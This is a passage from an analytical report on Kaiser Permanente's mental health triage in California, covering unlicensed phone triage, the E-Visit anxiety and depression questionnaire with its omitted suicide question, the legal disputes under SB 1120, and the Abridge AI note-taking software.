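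Fred Seavey, NUHW's research director, told Anderson that Kaiser instructs clerks to finish calls within two and a half minutes. Kaiser said it sets no limit and tracks average call length only to plan staffing.

### More than 70 reported cases

NUHW says that between January and July 2025, therapists in Northern California reported more than 70 examples of the new system harming patients' care. In some, representatives failed to identify high-risk patients. Others involved delays, distressing conversations about trauma, or patients who did not know what to do next because nobody had explained it. NUHW does not say how many cases were of each kind.

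The case it describes in most detail reached the union in March 2025, on a form that therapists use to report unsafe assignments. A new patient had attempted suicide by overdosing on pills and called Kaiser about a week later. The representative asked the scripted question about the last five days. The patient said no, and the representative booked a routine intake appointment more than a week away. The patient had been having thoughts of self-harm since the call, and within minutes of starting the appointment, the therapist placed them on an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold. An ambulance took the patient to the emergency room, and the hospital admitted them.

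The account comes from the therapist, and NUHW offers no recording of the call. If it is accurate, the script failed badly. Therapists told the union that no evidence supports a five-day window, and Kaiser's script for children looks back two weeks. A question about past suicide attempts might have revealed this one, and an unlicensed employee could ask it and transfer anyone who said yes. The case is strong evidence against this script, but weaker evidence that only a therapist could have handled the call. A therapist might still have heard something in the patient's voice or asked a second question after the "no."

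The delays are less dramatic and probably more common. A representative who doesn't recognize a caller's drinking problem may book an ordinary therapy intake. The caller then waits up to 10 business days to see a therapist, who refers them to the addiction department. A severely depressed caller may go to an outside vendor meant for milder cases, whose therapist sends them back to Kaiser. Patients can end up paying for appointments that didn't help them.

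Kaiser staff gave Romeo similar accounts in 2026. Khalsa said she had seen the new system miss self-harm and previous suicide attempts. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain program, said some patients she had referred for psychiatric care never heard from anyone, or ended up in group classes when they needed more. The story first appeared in Capital & Main, which discloses that NUHW and CNA help fund the publication.

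### How much the cases prove

The union collected the 70 cases from its own members and used them in a campaign against the system. It filed the April complaint in the 25th week of the southern therapists' strike, and the July complaint as the northern contract talks were getting under way. The cases may still be accurate, but nobody independent has checked them. Therapists are also more likely to notice and report failures than correct bookings, which look to them like ordinary appointments.

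The 70 cases are also hard to interpret without the total number of calls. NUHW says that Kaiser triages "thousands" of people this way each week. If that means 2,000, representatives handled about 56,000 callers between January and mid-July 2025, and the 70 cases amount to one in 800 callers. The true error rate could be far higher, because nobody reviewed the other calls and many therapists who saw a mistake may not have reported it.

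Licensed therapists also miss suicidal patients, so even a true rate of missed cases would need to be compared with the rate for the old triage clinicians, which NUHW does not give. The union also does not say what eventually happened to most of the 70 patients.

Kaiser has the records to count, for 2023 and 2024 separately, how many callers given routine appointments attempted suicide, went to an emergency room or were put on a psychiatric hold before they were seen. But Kaiser introduced its online questionnaire in late 2023, which complicates comparing the two years. If people with milder symptoms moved to the website, those still calling would be sicker on average, and outcomes could worsen even if telephone triage had not.

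In a more direct test, licensed clinicians would call back a random sample of people on the day the script classed them as routine. Without knowing the script's result, they would decide how soon each person needed to be seen. Because clinicians also disagree with one another, they would do the same for a sample of people another clinician had already triaged. If the script had classed many more urgent cases as routine than the triaging clinicians had, that would prove the union's claim.

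Kaiser's figures on waiting times cannot show whether the script correctly identifies urgent cases. Kaiser Permanente's *Update on mental health program progress* (2025) reports "significant improvements in access," and Kaiser told LAist that it was exceeding the state's requirements for timely care. But if the script classed a caller who needed help within 48 hours as routine, an appointment with a therapist on the ninth business day would still count as on time.

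### What the regulator has found

By July 2026, the DMHC had announced no finding on either 2025 complaint. In a new complaint that month, NUHW (2026) described the problems in the northern complaint as "still unaddressed." The new complaint was mainly about the online questionnaire but repeated the union's case against telephone triage. Abridged reported that the DMHC told CalMatters it was investigating the new complaint but that the details were confidential. NUHW has also filed a charge over the telephone system with the National Labor Relations Board, saying that Kaiser ignored its requests for information.

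The nearest thing to a finding came in February 2025, before both complaints, when the DMHC reported that Kaiser had failed to correct 19 of 20 deficiencies from a 2022 investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025). One deficiency was that Kaiser did too little to ensure that patients were properly screened for suicide risk. The DMHC wrote, in a passage that NUHW quotes, that professional standards require "clinicians" to do this screening, including during triage.

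This only partly supports the union. The same report describes the southern screening as part of how Kaiser triages its members, which contradicts Kaiser's claim that its clerks do not triage. But the DMHC did not cite Kaiser for using clerks or an algorithm to triage. The deficiencies also date from 2022, two years before the northern system began, so they are not findings about that system. According to LAist, the DMHC planned a follow-up survey within 18 months of the report. Kaiser was still reporting its progress to the DMHC in April 2026, in its *Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026).

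## The online questionnaire for anxiety and depression

Since late 2023, Kaiser members in Northern California who think they have anxiety or depression have been able to use the E-Visit, a questionnaire on Kaiser's website that produces a recommendation within seconds, instead of telephoning. On July 20, 2026, NUHW complained to the DMHC and the US Department of Labor that the E-Visit was a "fully autonomous" triage system and broke state law. According to Abridged, the DMHC called this the first union complaint about a health plan's use of algorithms or AI in mental health care. But NUHW's April 2025 complaint about Southern California also concerned an algorithm.

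The new complaint includes screenshots of the form and its recommendations, so there is much better evidence about how the E-Visit works than about the telephone calls. The evidence of harm is weaker, because NUHW doesn't describe any patient in the complaint whom the E-Visit sent to the wrong place.

### Fifteen questions on three pages

A member logs in, opens the E-Visit tab and picks "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms. On the next page, Kaiser states that this E-Visit is for "non-urgent anxiety and depression concerns only" and tells anyone with an emergency to call 911 or go to the nearest hospital. It tells members who have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms to call their local mental health clinic. NUHW objects that people with psychosis may be unable to recognize it.

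Kaiser ends the warnings by telling members that "treatment decisions are based on your answers" and that inaccurate answers can be harmful. On the next page, it tells them that they are providing information "to your doctor" and that their answers will go into their medical record. Members then confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

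All 15 questions are about problems that have bothered the member over the past two weeks. They come from two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

| Page | Depression questions | Anxiety questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little interest or pleasure; feeling down or hopeless | Feeling nervous; being unable to stop worrying |
| 2 | Sleep; tiredness; appetite; feeling like a failure; concentration; moving slowly or being fidgety | None |
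| 3 | None | Worrying too much; trouble relaxing; restlessness; irritability; fear that something awful might happen |

For each problem the member chooses "not at all" (0 points), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3). Adding up the points gives one score for depression and another for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, mild depression starts at 5 points, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 runs from 0 to 21, with mild anxiety starting at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. Kaiser includes only eight of the nine PHQ-9 questions, so the highest possible depression score on the E-Visit is 24.

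A member who has felt down, lost interest in things, slept badly and been tired on more than half the days scores 8 points for depression. If she has also had a poor appetite and felt like a failure on several days, her score rises to 10, which is moderate depression. Had she answered "not at all" about her appetite, she would have scored 9, which is mild. If she has also been nervous and worried too much on more than half the days (4 points), and been unable to stop worrying and had trouble relaxing on several days (2 points), her anxiety score is 6, which is mild.

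NUHW uses the same boundary between 9 and 10 to argue that cut points can separate patients who are almost equally ill. This is a fair criticism of cut points in general, but the union's own trials suggest that this boundary makes no difference on the E-Visit.

### The union's four trials

NUHW documented four completed E-Visits from April to June 2026, one in each of four severity bands.

| Date in 2026 | Depression score | Anxiety score | Recommendation |
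|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress management support, self-care apps or health education classes; the member could also contact the local clinic |
| June 1 | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| April 23 | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| June 5 | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

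The members with mild and moderate scores got the same offer. They could book with Meru Health, an outside company, or choose "I do not want to book an appointment." Neither group got a button for a Kaiser therapist. The woman in the example above would probably have received the Meru offer whether she scored 9 or 10.

The form described this as therapy "with a mental health therapist," which is true but incomplete. According to Romeo, Meru Health is a 12-week program with short videos, activities in an app and up to four remote sessions with a licensed therapist. Marcucci-Morris, the therapist on NUHW's bargaining team, said that it was "not weekly therapy" and that many of her patients had come back from it worse than when they started. She wouldn't normally see patients who improved and had no reason to return, so her experience can't show how often the program fails. Four sessions may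 well be enough for someone with a score of 7, but it is harder to be confident about someone with a score of 14, at the top of the moderate range, without knowing more about them.

NUHW says that Kaiser "denied therapy" to the member with minimal scores. That is too strong, because the form also invited the member to contact the local clinic, and two answers of "several days" do not clearly show a need for therapy.

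A better criticism is that the form ended after the first page. A member who gave the same answers on that page could have had every problem on pages two and three nearly every day, which would have meant a depression score of 19 and an anxiety score of 16. Few people would answer like that. Still, someone who sleeps badly, can't eat and feels like a failure may not describe themselves as "down," and would never have seen the E-Visit's questions about those other problems.

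In the severe trial, the member answered "nearly every day" to every question. NUHW complains that the E-Visit didn't tell the member how soon the first appointment would be and may not have offered an urgent one. The union doesn't report what dates were available, so the appointment could have been the next morning or nine days away. The E-Visit also offered Two Chairs, which is strange because, according to the same complaint, people who telephone can get it only if their symptoms are "mild to moderate." Either Kaiser applies different rules online, or NUHW has misunderstood one of the two systems.

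Four trials are too few to determine the exact thresholds. A Kaiser therapist became an option somewhere above a depression score of 14 and an anxiety score of 13, but nobody tested the scores between those and the maximum. The two scores also rose together across the trials, so it is unclear whether a member with severe depression and little anxiety would be offered Meru or a Kaiser therapist. Ten or twenty more trials, each changing one answer, would have revealed much of the rule.

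### What the scores can detect

Both questionnaires are reasonably good at finding people who may have a disorder. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025) reports that Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 44,503 people who had taken the PHQ-9. Measured against diagnostic interviews, a cutoff of 10 correctly identified 85% of people with depression (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85% of people without it (specificity).

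If 400 of every 1,000 E-Visit users had major depression, a cutoff of 10 would identify 340 of them and miss 60. It would also flag 90 of the 600 who didn't. The cutoff is useful for deciding whom a clinician should talk to, but its error rate would be high for a tool used without that conversation.

The evidence on the GAD-7 is less consistent. In the original validation study, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% for generalized anxiety disorder, according to *Sex-based disparities in the association between uric acid levels and anxiety* (2025). The questionnaire did worse among 1,467 primary care patients in Latvia. *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* (2026) reports that a good balance between sensitivity and specificity required lowering the cutoff to 5, which gave a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 70%.

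The two anxiety questions on the E-Visit's first page make up a short test called the GAD-2. In the Latvian study, the test at a cutoff of 2 missed about 35% of the patients who had any of the anxiety disorders studied. The member in the minimal trial scored 1, below that cutoff. If Kaiser ends the form early for everyone who gives such answers, it will miss some people with anxiety disorders. However, Kaiser hasn't published its rule, and a higher score on the two depression questions might keep the form going.

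A bigger gap in the evidence is that these studies compared scores with diagnoses, not with the treatment people needed. None tested whether a person who scores 14 does as well with Meru as with weekly therapy. NUHW argues that a clinician must weigh a score alongside things like a patient's history, safety and ability to function. Kaiser could check whether this matters by following E-Visit users with the same score who went to different treatments, though it would have to allow for the possibility that sicker or more determined people pushed for a therapist.

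### The missing question about suicide

The PHQ-9 question that Kaiser leaves out concerns "thoughts that you would be better off dead, or of hurting yourself." NUHW objects partly because omitting it departs from a validated test. This is the weaker part of its criticism, since researchers often use the other eight questions as a separate test, the PHQ-8. The PHQ-8 is about as accurate as the full version at detecting depression, according to *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience* (2026). In Spanish primary care, *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* (2023) found that the two versions had almost the same internal consistency, with reliability coefficients of 0.83 and 0.84.

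The omitted question is the form's only direct one about suicide. The other eight answers are a poor substitute, because two people can each score 14 on the E-Visit even if only one of them thinks about suicide every day. *Examination of the Potential Moderating Role of Psychological Wellbeing* reports results from Simon and colleagues, who studied clinical patients. After adjustment for scores on the other eight questions, a worse answer to the ninth was still associated with a higher risk of a later suicide attempt (hazard ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.04) and of death by suicide (hazard ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.41).

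Earlier studies put the ninth question's sensitivity for suicidal thoughts at 84% to 90% and its specificity at 69% to 74%, according to *Relationships between PTSD severity and suicidal ideation in Cambodian women* (2026). It would therefore miss at least a tenth of people with such thoughts and wrongly flag more than a quarter of those without them. Clinicians would have to spend time talking to everyone it flagged.

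Researchers who drop the question about suicide usually have a practical reason. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* (2014), a study of American patients, left it out because not all the interviewers were trained mental health providers. *Research disruption during PhD studies and its impact on mental health* (2023), an online survey of doctoral students, used the PHQ-8 because the researchers could not help a suicidal respondent from a distance. Neither reason fits Kaiser very well, because it has licensed therapists at its Regional Triage Center and the E-Visit could direct members to call them immediately after a worrying answer.

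Kaiser relies instead on an instruction at the start for members with thoughts of self-harm to call their clinic. This is partly sensible, because a person in danger should not be filling in a form for non-urgent problems. But the instruction works only if the member reads it, recognizes that it applies and calls, which is a lot to ask of someone who is severely depressed. A member who ignores it can complete the questionnaire without Kaiser learning of the danger. If the call goes to the call center, the member may face the scripted questions that NUHW says have already failed to detect a suicide attempt.

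The DMHC's February 2025 report faulted Kaiser over suicide screening. A footnote cites a standard from the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations. The standard requires a validated screening tool and names the PHQ-9 as one example. If the result suggests suicidal thoughts, a fuller risk assessment must follow.

The DMHC's finding concerned Kaiser's quality oversight, and the deficiencies predated the E-Visit, so NUHW is wrong to say that the DMHC cited Kaiser for "this precise violation." But if the DMHC applies the same standard to the E-Visit and decides that the form is triage, Kaiser will have difficulty defending it, because Kaiser took a questionnaire that the Joint Commission accepts as a suicide screen and removed the question about suicide.

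More advanced software is not an obvious replacement for the questionnaire. Kaiser Permanente's *Delivery Science Grants Program* (2026) discusses machine-learning models that estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. Kaiser's researchers write that there are "no clear implementation pathways" for using these predictions in care. They also mention a concern that the models could worsen inequality if the training data are incomplete for people who have trouble getting care.

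### How other automated triage works

Using a questionnaire to direct mental health patients is not unusual, and some published work on automated triage is favorable. The systems in that work differ from the E-Visit mainly in what happens to people at high risk.

A Canadian project appears to have used more AI than Kaiser's E-Visit while also involving clinicians more. Patients described their problems by typing or speaking, then completed the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a separate suicide questionnaire. According to *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative* (2025), the program wrote a report for the clinical team recommending an intensity of care. When it identified a patient as high-risk, it notified a psychiatrist and a nurse, who contacted the patient.

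STAND, an American program for young adults, uses an online test that adapts its questions to earlier answers and takes less than five minutes. According to *Anxiety and depression in emerging adults* (2025), the results, which include a score for suicide severity, determine each person's first level of care. Participants repeat the test every week, and the program can adjust their care if they get worse, which makes a mistake in the first recommendation less serious. NUHW doesn't say whether Kaiser checks on E-Visit users after they start with Meru or choose an app, and Kaiser hasn't said in its public replies that it does.

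The commercial platform in *Addressing the Gap* (2025) is closer to the E-Visit. Employers offer it to their staff, and it bases its care recommendations partly on PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. But it also covers well-being, how far symptoms interfere with daily life, and whether the person would rather work alone, in a group or one-on-one. The E-Visit's 15 questions cover none of these. A member with a moderate score who would much prefer to see someone in person cannot say so on the form.

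The most favorable accuracy figures come from general medicine. Eleven of Sweden's 21 health regions use 1177-direct, a symptom checker that can give self-care advice, refer a patient to a nurse or recommend an emergency department. Researchers tested it on invented cases modeled on real ones that people had got wrong in telephone triage. *Factors affecting nurses' acceptance of a digital triage platform* (2026) reports that, judged against national guidelines, it was accurate in 91% of cases and safe in 94%. Because the test used only cases modeled on human errors, it can't show whether the symptom checker or telephone triage is better overall. Invented patients also don't play down their symptoms, and Marcucci-Morris worries most that real patients will.

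Even so, Kaiser or the DMHC could easily run a similar test of the E-Visit. A panel of clinicians would write a few hundred cases, including suicidal patients and people with mania or a drinking problem, and agree on the right care for each. Someone would then enter the answers each patient would probably give.

The E-Visit measures how severe a person's symptoms are, which is related to urgency but not the same. A person with moderate depression who has just lost a job and has a gun at home may need help sooner than someone with a higher score. Other researchers are trying to measure urgency more directly. In *Service Urgency for Children and Youth*, Stewart, Withers and Poss (2026) developed an algorithm that uses routinely collected clinical information to identify children who need mental health care urgently, partly to address inconsistent triage.

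A service in Stockholm kept the convenience of an app but had clinicians assess patients remotely. *Telepsychiatry for mental health triage* (2026) found that the service referred 82% of the 172 people it assessed to primary care, and that 12% needed specialist psychiatric follow-up. This gives some support to Kaiser's assumption that many people who ask for help don't need the most specialized care. In Stockholm, though, a clinician spoke to each patient before deciding what care they needed.

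Rush, writing for the medical publisher JMIR in 2026, thinks combining software with human expertise works best. She reports that digital triage can make decisions more consistent but can also inherit and amplify bias. For the E-Visit, the obvious way to combine the two would be to have a clinician call anyone with a high score or a worrying answer.

### Does a scoring rule count under the law?

NUHW relies heavily on a state law about software in health insurance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added a passage to section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code. The passage took effect in January 2025 and applies to health plans that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in deciding whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking" or harm the patient, even indirectly. It also may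 not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a competent licensed professional may judge.

Kaiser denies that the E-Visit uses AI for clinical decisions, but that may not help it much under this law. The law defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs." A fixed scoring rule probably falls outside the definition, because the program only adds up the points.

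But the law also covers algorithms, and it defines neither "algorithm" nor "other software tool," as the law firm Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* points out. *SB 1120* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, described algorithms as "sets of rules" that turn inputs into outputs. The E-Visit fits that description, and Kaiser Permanente has written that it regularly reviews its "e-visit questionnaires and algorithms."

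Kaiser could argue that the legislature had only sophisticated programs in mind, since the committee repeatedly wrote of AI and "other similar tools." But that reading would give the words "other software tool" very little effect. NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, told Becker's Behavioral Health that the E-Visit breaks the law "whether or not it technically employs AI" (*Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*). She is probably right that the AI label doesn't decide the matter.

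### Is a recommendation a coverage decision?

NUHW's argument is weaker here. The law concerns utilization review, the process in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care. Typically a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment, and the insurer agrees, refuses, delays or offers something else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth, another insurer, of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitation for elderly patients. The bill's author said he was worried about automated tools "inaccurately denying provider requests."

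The law firm Reed Smith (2024), which called the law "both prescriptive and vague," read it as covering requests by health care providers. Much of the text supports that reading. For example, the professional who decides on medical necessity must consider "the requesting provider's recommendation." An E-Visit has no requesting provider, because the member opens it before any doctor has requested anything.

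Some of the wording supports NUHW's position. One paragraph applies the rules to the review of "requests for covered health care services," without specifying who makes the request. The committee also thought the bill would ensure human oversight of AI "used to decide the level of care a person receives, if any," a phrase that fits triage and insurance review equally well. NUHW also argues that the recommendation controls members' access to covered therapy, because they can't get it without a referral from Kaiser.

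Suppose the member who scored 14 rejects the recommendation, calls the clinic and asks for a Kaiser therapist. If the clinic books one within the legal time limit, the E-Visit has only given advice. If the clinic tells the member to try Meru first because of the score, the software has in practice modified the member's care. NUHW's screenshots don't show what happens after a member rejects the recommendation, and the union doesn't report that anyone made such a call.

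An earlier NUHW complaint may fit the law's purpose better. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the union complained in 2024 that Rula Health, a Kaiser contractor, was using automated reviews of whether patients needed therapy. Such reviews are much closer to ordinary utilization review, although the new law was not yet in force then.

NUHW also makes arguments that don't depend on the 2024 law. It cites the state's definition of triage, which requires a qualified health professional. That definition appears in a section on telephone services, and Kaiser can answer that it offers the E-Visit in addition to the telephone. But this defense works only if the telephone service is lawful, and NUHW disputes that because unlicensed staff answer the calls.

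NUHW also says that section 1374.721 of the same code allows health plans to choose a patient's level of mental health care using only certain assessments that look at several aspects of the patient's life, including LOCUS for mental health and the ASAM criteria for addiction. This may be the union's most promising argument, because the problem that the DMHC described in its 2023 settlement with Kaiser also included the use of questionnaire scores in place of professional guidelines. Kaiser would have to argue that choosing between an app, Meru and a therapist is not a decision about level of care.

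The union's claim that the E-Visit practices psychology and counseling without a license seems less promising. It relies partly on a definition of assessment that includes "administering, scoring, and interpreting tests." If the law is read broadly enough to cover the E-Visit, it might also forbid any website that scores the PHQ-9 for its visitors.

The union also sent its complaint to the US Department of Labor. The department's February 2026 settlement limits how Kaiser's providers may use the behavioral health index. The E-Visit uses different scores at an earlier stage, so it is unclear whether those limits cover it. Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that the federal case did not involve AI.

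California lawmakers were considering another bill in August 2026, AB 1979, which would ban clinical decisions based solely on AI output, according to Romeo. NUHW supports it. The bill might not affect the E-Visit if it covers only AI and the E-Visit is a fixed scoring rule.

### Who reads the answers?

Kaiser's published description of e-visits doesn't match what the union found. In a December 2025 article, Kaiser wrote that a health care professional reviews a member's answers and that the member gets a secure message "within 4 hours, and usually sooner." The message might contain medical advice, a prescription or a recommendation for a further visit. But timestamps on the screenshots from all four of NUHW's trials show that the recommendation appeared within seconds, too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the answers.

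The two accounts could both be true. Kaiser was describing e-visits in general, which then covered about 30 health concerns, and the one for anxiety and depression may work differently. A clinician might also read the answers after the member has seen the recommendation. The screenshots can't rule that out, and NUHW doesn't say whether the four members received a message afterward. A later review could help a member in danger only if the clinician contacted them, and by then the member might have booked with Meru or given up.

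Leaving out the question about suicide is harder to justify if a professional reads the answers. Four hours would be too long for a suicidal person to wait with no response, but the form could show an urgent warning immediately and the professional could follow up.

The December article also reported favorable research, though not on mental health. Kaiser's researchers studied e-visits in 2024 for urinary tract infections, acne, seasonal allergies and travel advice. Between 0.1% and 6.5% of patients needed follow-up care within seven days, similar to the rates for other kinds of visit. The researchers cautioned that people with milder symptoms might have been more likely to choose the online option. A week is also too short to judge treatment for depression, and few follow-up visits could mean that patients had stopped looking for help.

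Kaiser replied more fully to the complaint in Becker's Behavioral Health, saying it had developed the E-Visit with input from therapists and NUHW representatives. NUHW does not mention this in the complaint. Union involvement would not make the tool legal, but it would weaken the impression that Kaiser had imposed it. Kaiser did not name the representatives or say whether they had approved leaving out the question or choosing Meru.

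Kaiser also describes the E-Visit as "an additional path to getting care — not the only path," and says that every screen gives a phone number for reaching "a live person," KQED reported. This answers NUHW's claim that Kaiser "requires" members to use the questionnaire, though the union's next sentence says only that they are "encouraged" to use it. The live person may not be a clinician, however. Chambers went further in an email to Romeo, writing that licensed clinicians make all triage decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a form that directs people to apps, Meru or a therapist before any clinician can have seen their answers, unless choosing among these doesn't count as triage.

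Therapists say they can see the results. Marcucci-Morris told Abridged that her new patients' symptoms had become much more serious because "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator" had wrongly decided they could wait. Her statement doesn't separate the effects of the E-Visit from those of the telephone calls. Kaiser's therapists would see sicker patients even if the E-Visit worked perfectly, because it sends people with milder symptoms elsewhere. To show that the E-Visit was at fault, NUHW would need cases in which it recommended Meru or self-care to people who turned out to need urgent help.

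The DMHC, which was investigating the complaint in July 2026, has the power to obtain information that the four trials could not provide. The 2024 law requires health plans to let the department inspect software they use in utilization review, and to disclose in their written policies how they use and oversee it. Kaiser's records would also show whether and when a clinician read each member's answers.

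## AI note-taking in medical visits and therapy sessions

Abridge, the program that drafts notes for some Kaiser therapists, is certainly AI, whereas people disagree about whether the E-Visit is. Kaiser's doctors mostly seem to like Abridge, but its therapists are more divided, partly because of what their patients tell them and partly because they wonder what Kaiser will do with any time the program saves.

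### From conversation to clinical note

Kaiser requires clinicians to get a patient's consent before recording. If the patient agrees, the program records and transcribes the whole visit, and a generative model condenses the transcript into a draft note. According to Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note-taking*, the doctor can edit the draft before adding it to the medical record. Kaiser told the Los Angeles Times that it encrypts the recordings and transcripts and permanently deletes them within 14 days. The finished note, including any details from the conversation, stays in the record.

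Mistakes can enter when the software transcribes speech or when it drafts the note. Suppose a patient says, "I haven't thought about hurting myself since March." If the transcript misses "haven't," most therapists would notice the result. But if the transcript is right and the draft leaves out "since March," a recent history of suicidal thoughts becomes a simple denial. This error is harder to catch because the sentence reads well and is nearly what the patient said. The main safeguard is the clinician's review, which works best while the clinician still remembers the conversation.

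Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, likes having the transcript to check when she finishes her notes at the end of a busy day. In Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, she calls the drafts "pretty darn good." But she wants Kaiser to destroy each recording as soon as she has completed the note. The American Psychological Association advises keeping such data for the minimum time necessary, and two weeks seems longer than necessary for a note she finishes the same evening. A longer period helps clinicians who are behind with their notes, though, and leaves time to check a note that a patient disputes.

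Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced the rollout of Abridge in August 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that the program became available at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices in eight states and Washington, DC, after more than a thousand clinicians assessed it. In a promotional video, Kaiser's vice president of AI, Daniel Yang, called the rollout the largest deployment of generative AI in clinical medicine in the country, and perhaps the world.

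*AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, gives the best figure on how much AI note-taking software is used. Doctors in Kaiser's northern medical group used it more than 2.5 million times in about a year. The figure covers only doctors, so it doesn't show how many therapists record their sessions.

### Twenty-three seconds a visit

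Kaiser's researchers estimated that the software saved those doctors nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in the year, or about 23 seconds for each of its 2.5 million uses.

Some doctors, such as slow typists or those with complicated patients, may save more time than the average. A doctor who isn't typing can also look at the patient, which matters even if the visit and the paperwork take just as long. Most of the doctors and patients Kaiser surveyed were pleased with the software. Still, an average saving of 23 seconds is weak evidence for the claim by Vincent Liu, a Kaiser research scientist, that "we have now shown that this technology alleviates workloads for doctors."

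The doctors could also choose whether to use the software, which makes the savings harder to interpret. Those who hated paperwork had more reason to try it, and those who found it unhelpful could stop, so the regular users probably included a high share of doctors it suited. Kaiser would get a more reliable estimate by randomly choosing which doctors received it first. Results from volunteers are a particularly poor guide to the effects of making the software compulsory.

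Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes how clinicians rated draft notes on a five-star scale and completed a survey about their accuracy, thoroughness and perceived bias. Andrew Bindman, Kaiser's chief medical officer, said the findings had helped it train physicians in how and when to use the tool. Such ratings help identify drafts that annoy doctors or need heavy editing, but they are much less useful for counting errors, because a doctor who overlooks a missing sentence will rate the note as if it were complete. Counting errors would require someone other than the treating doctor to compare drafts with recordings, which Kaiser could do within its 14 days if patients agreed.

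Ilana Marcucci-Morris of NUHW's bargaining team told San Francisco supervisors in July 2026 that she had seen AI make errors in patient care, according to KQED, which doesn't name the software. She does not use Abridge with her own patients, so she can't have been describing her own notes.

Most of this research comes from organizations with an interest in the result. Proof News reported that Abridge promotes studies co-authored by its own chief clinical officer. Kaiser's researchers were evaluating software that Kaiser had chosen to deploy, and its venture capital arm, Kaiser Permanente Ventures, has invested in Abridge. Kaiser says its investment decisions are "distinctly separate" from its other decisions. That may well be true of the decision to buy the software, which Kaiser had ordinary reasons to want, but Kaiser would still profit if Abridge became more valuable, and a large health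 system's favorable evaluation could help with that. Abridge raised $550 million in 2025 and reported a valuation of more than $5 billion. GovTech does not give the size of Kaiser's stake, so the strength of the incentive is unknown.

### Why therapy may be different

AI note-taking saves less writing in a therapy session than in a short medical visit, and it records far more conversation. Much of the note from a short medical visit consists of details such as symptoms, findings and prescriptions. Linda Michaels, a psychologist and co-founder of the advocacy group Psychotherapy Action Network, told Proof News that a therapy session lasts nearly an hour, but a therapist might write only a few sentences about the patient's progress.

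The benefit to doctors may not carry over to therapists. In a survey by UC Davis Health, another California health system, 23% of patients said their physicians seemed more focused on taking notes than on the patient, according to *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* in Becker's Hospital Review. Software can help with that, but a therapist who already listens for 50 minutes and writes notes afterward has less of this problem.

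The same survey is mildly reassuring about patients' attitudes. Of the about 1,900 people who replied, 48% thought AI transcription would be a good solution and 19% had concerns. Only 13% said they were uncomfortable being recorded, but 39% worried about the accuracy of the notes. However, only about a fifth of the patients who received the survey answered it, and their answers were about clinical visits in general. Patients who accept recording when they discuss a routine medical problem might object to it when they discuss more private matters, as in therapy.

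Therapists worry most about AI note-taking. "I believe recording a therapy session changes human behavior," Marcucci-Morris said in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). If she is right, the software could damage treatment even if every note were perfect, because a patient who holds back about drinking or suicidal thoughts gives the therapist less to work with.

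Kaiser's studies of doctors can't show whether this happens. Kaiser could look for it by giving recorded and unrecorded patients the same confidential questionnaire after a session that asks whether they kept anything back. It would have to compare similar patients, since those who refuse recording are probably more guarded to begin with. Until someone does this, both the objection and any confident denial of it rest on clinical experience.

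Close to half of Kaiser's mental health professionals in Northern California said they were uncomfortable with having AI tools such as Abridge in their work, according to a NUHW survey cited by GovTech. GovTech doesn't report how many people responded or what the other answer choices were. Therapists who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond, since their union ran the survey during a contract dispute. If the result is representative, at least half did not say they were uncomfortable, so the union's bargaining team may be more opposed to the software than its members are.

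### Consent from the patient and from the therapist

A Kaiser spokesperson told American Community Media, the news organization whose story The Markup carried, that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent." Therapists say the consent is often poorly informed. Several told American Community Media that the consent process does not cover how long Kaiser keeps recordings, where it keeps them or who can access them. Kaiser had not told the therapists either, so they could hardly explain it to patients. Marcucci-Morris said that when her committee asked about safeguards, managers replied that Kaiser complied with the rules and had experts to vet the technology. Kaiser has since given journalists some of the answers, including the 14-day limit, so it could presumably give them to patients in writing.

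She also objects to how clinicians introduce the software. They often tell patients that it reduces burnout and lets clinicians spend more time with their families, which may make a patient who likes her therapist feel guilty about refusing. Kaiser could easily avoid this by having clinicians explain what the program does without mentioning how it helps them.

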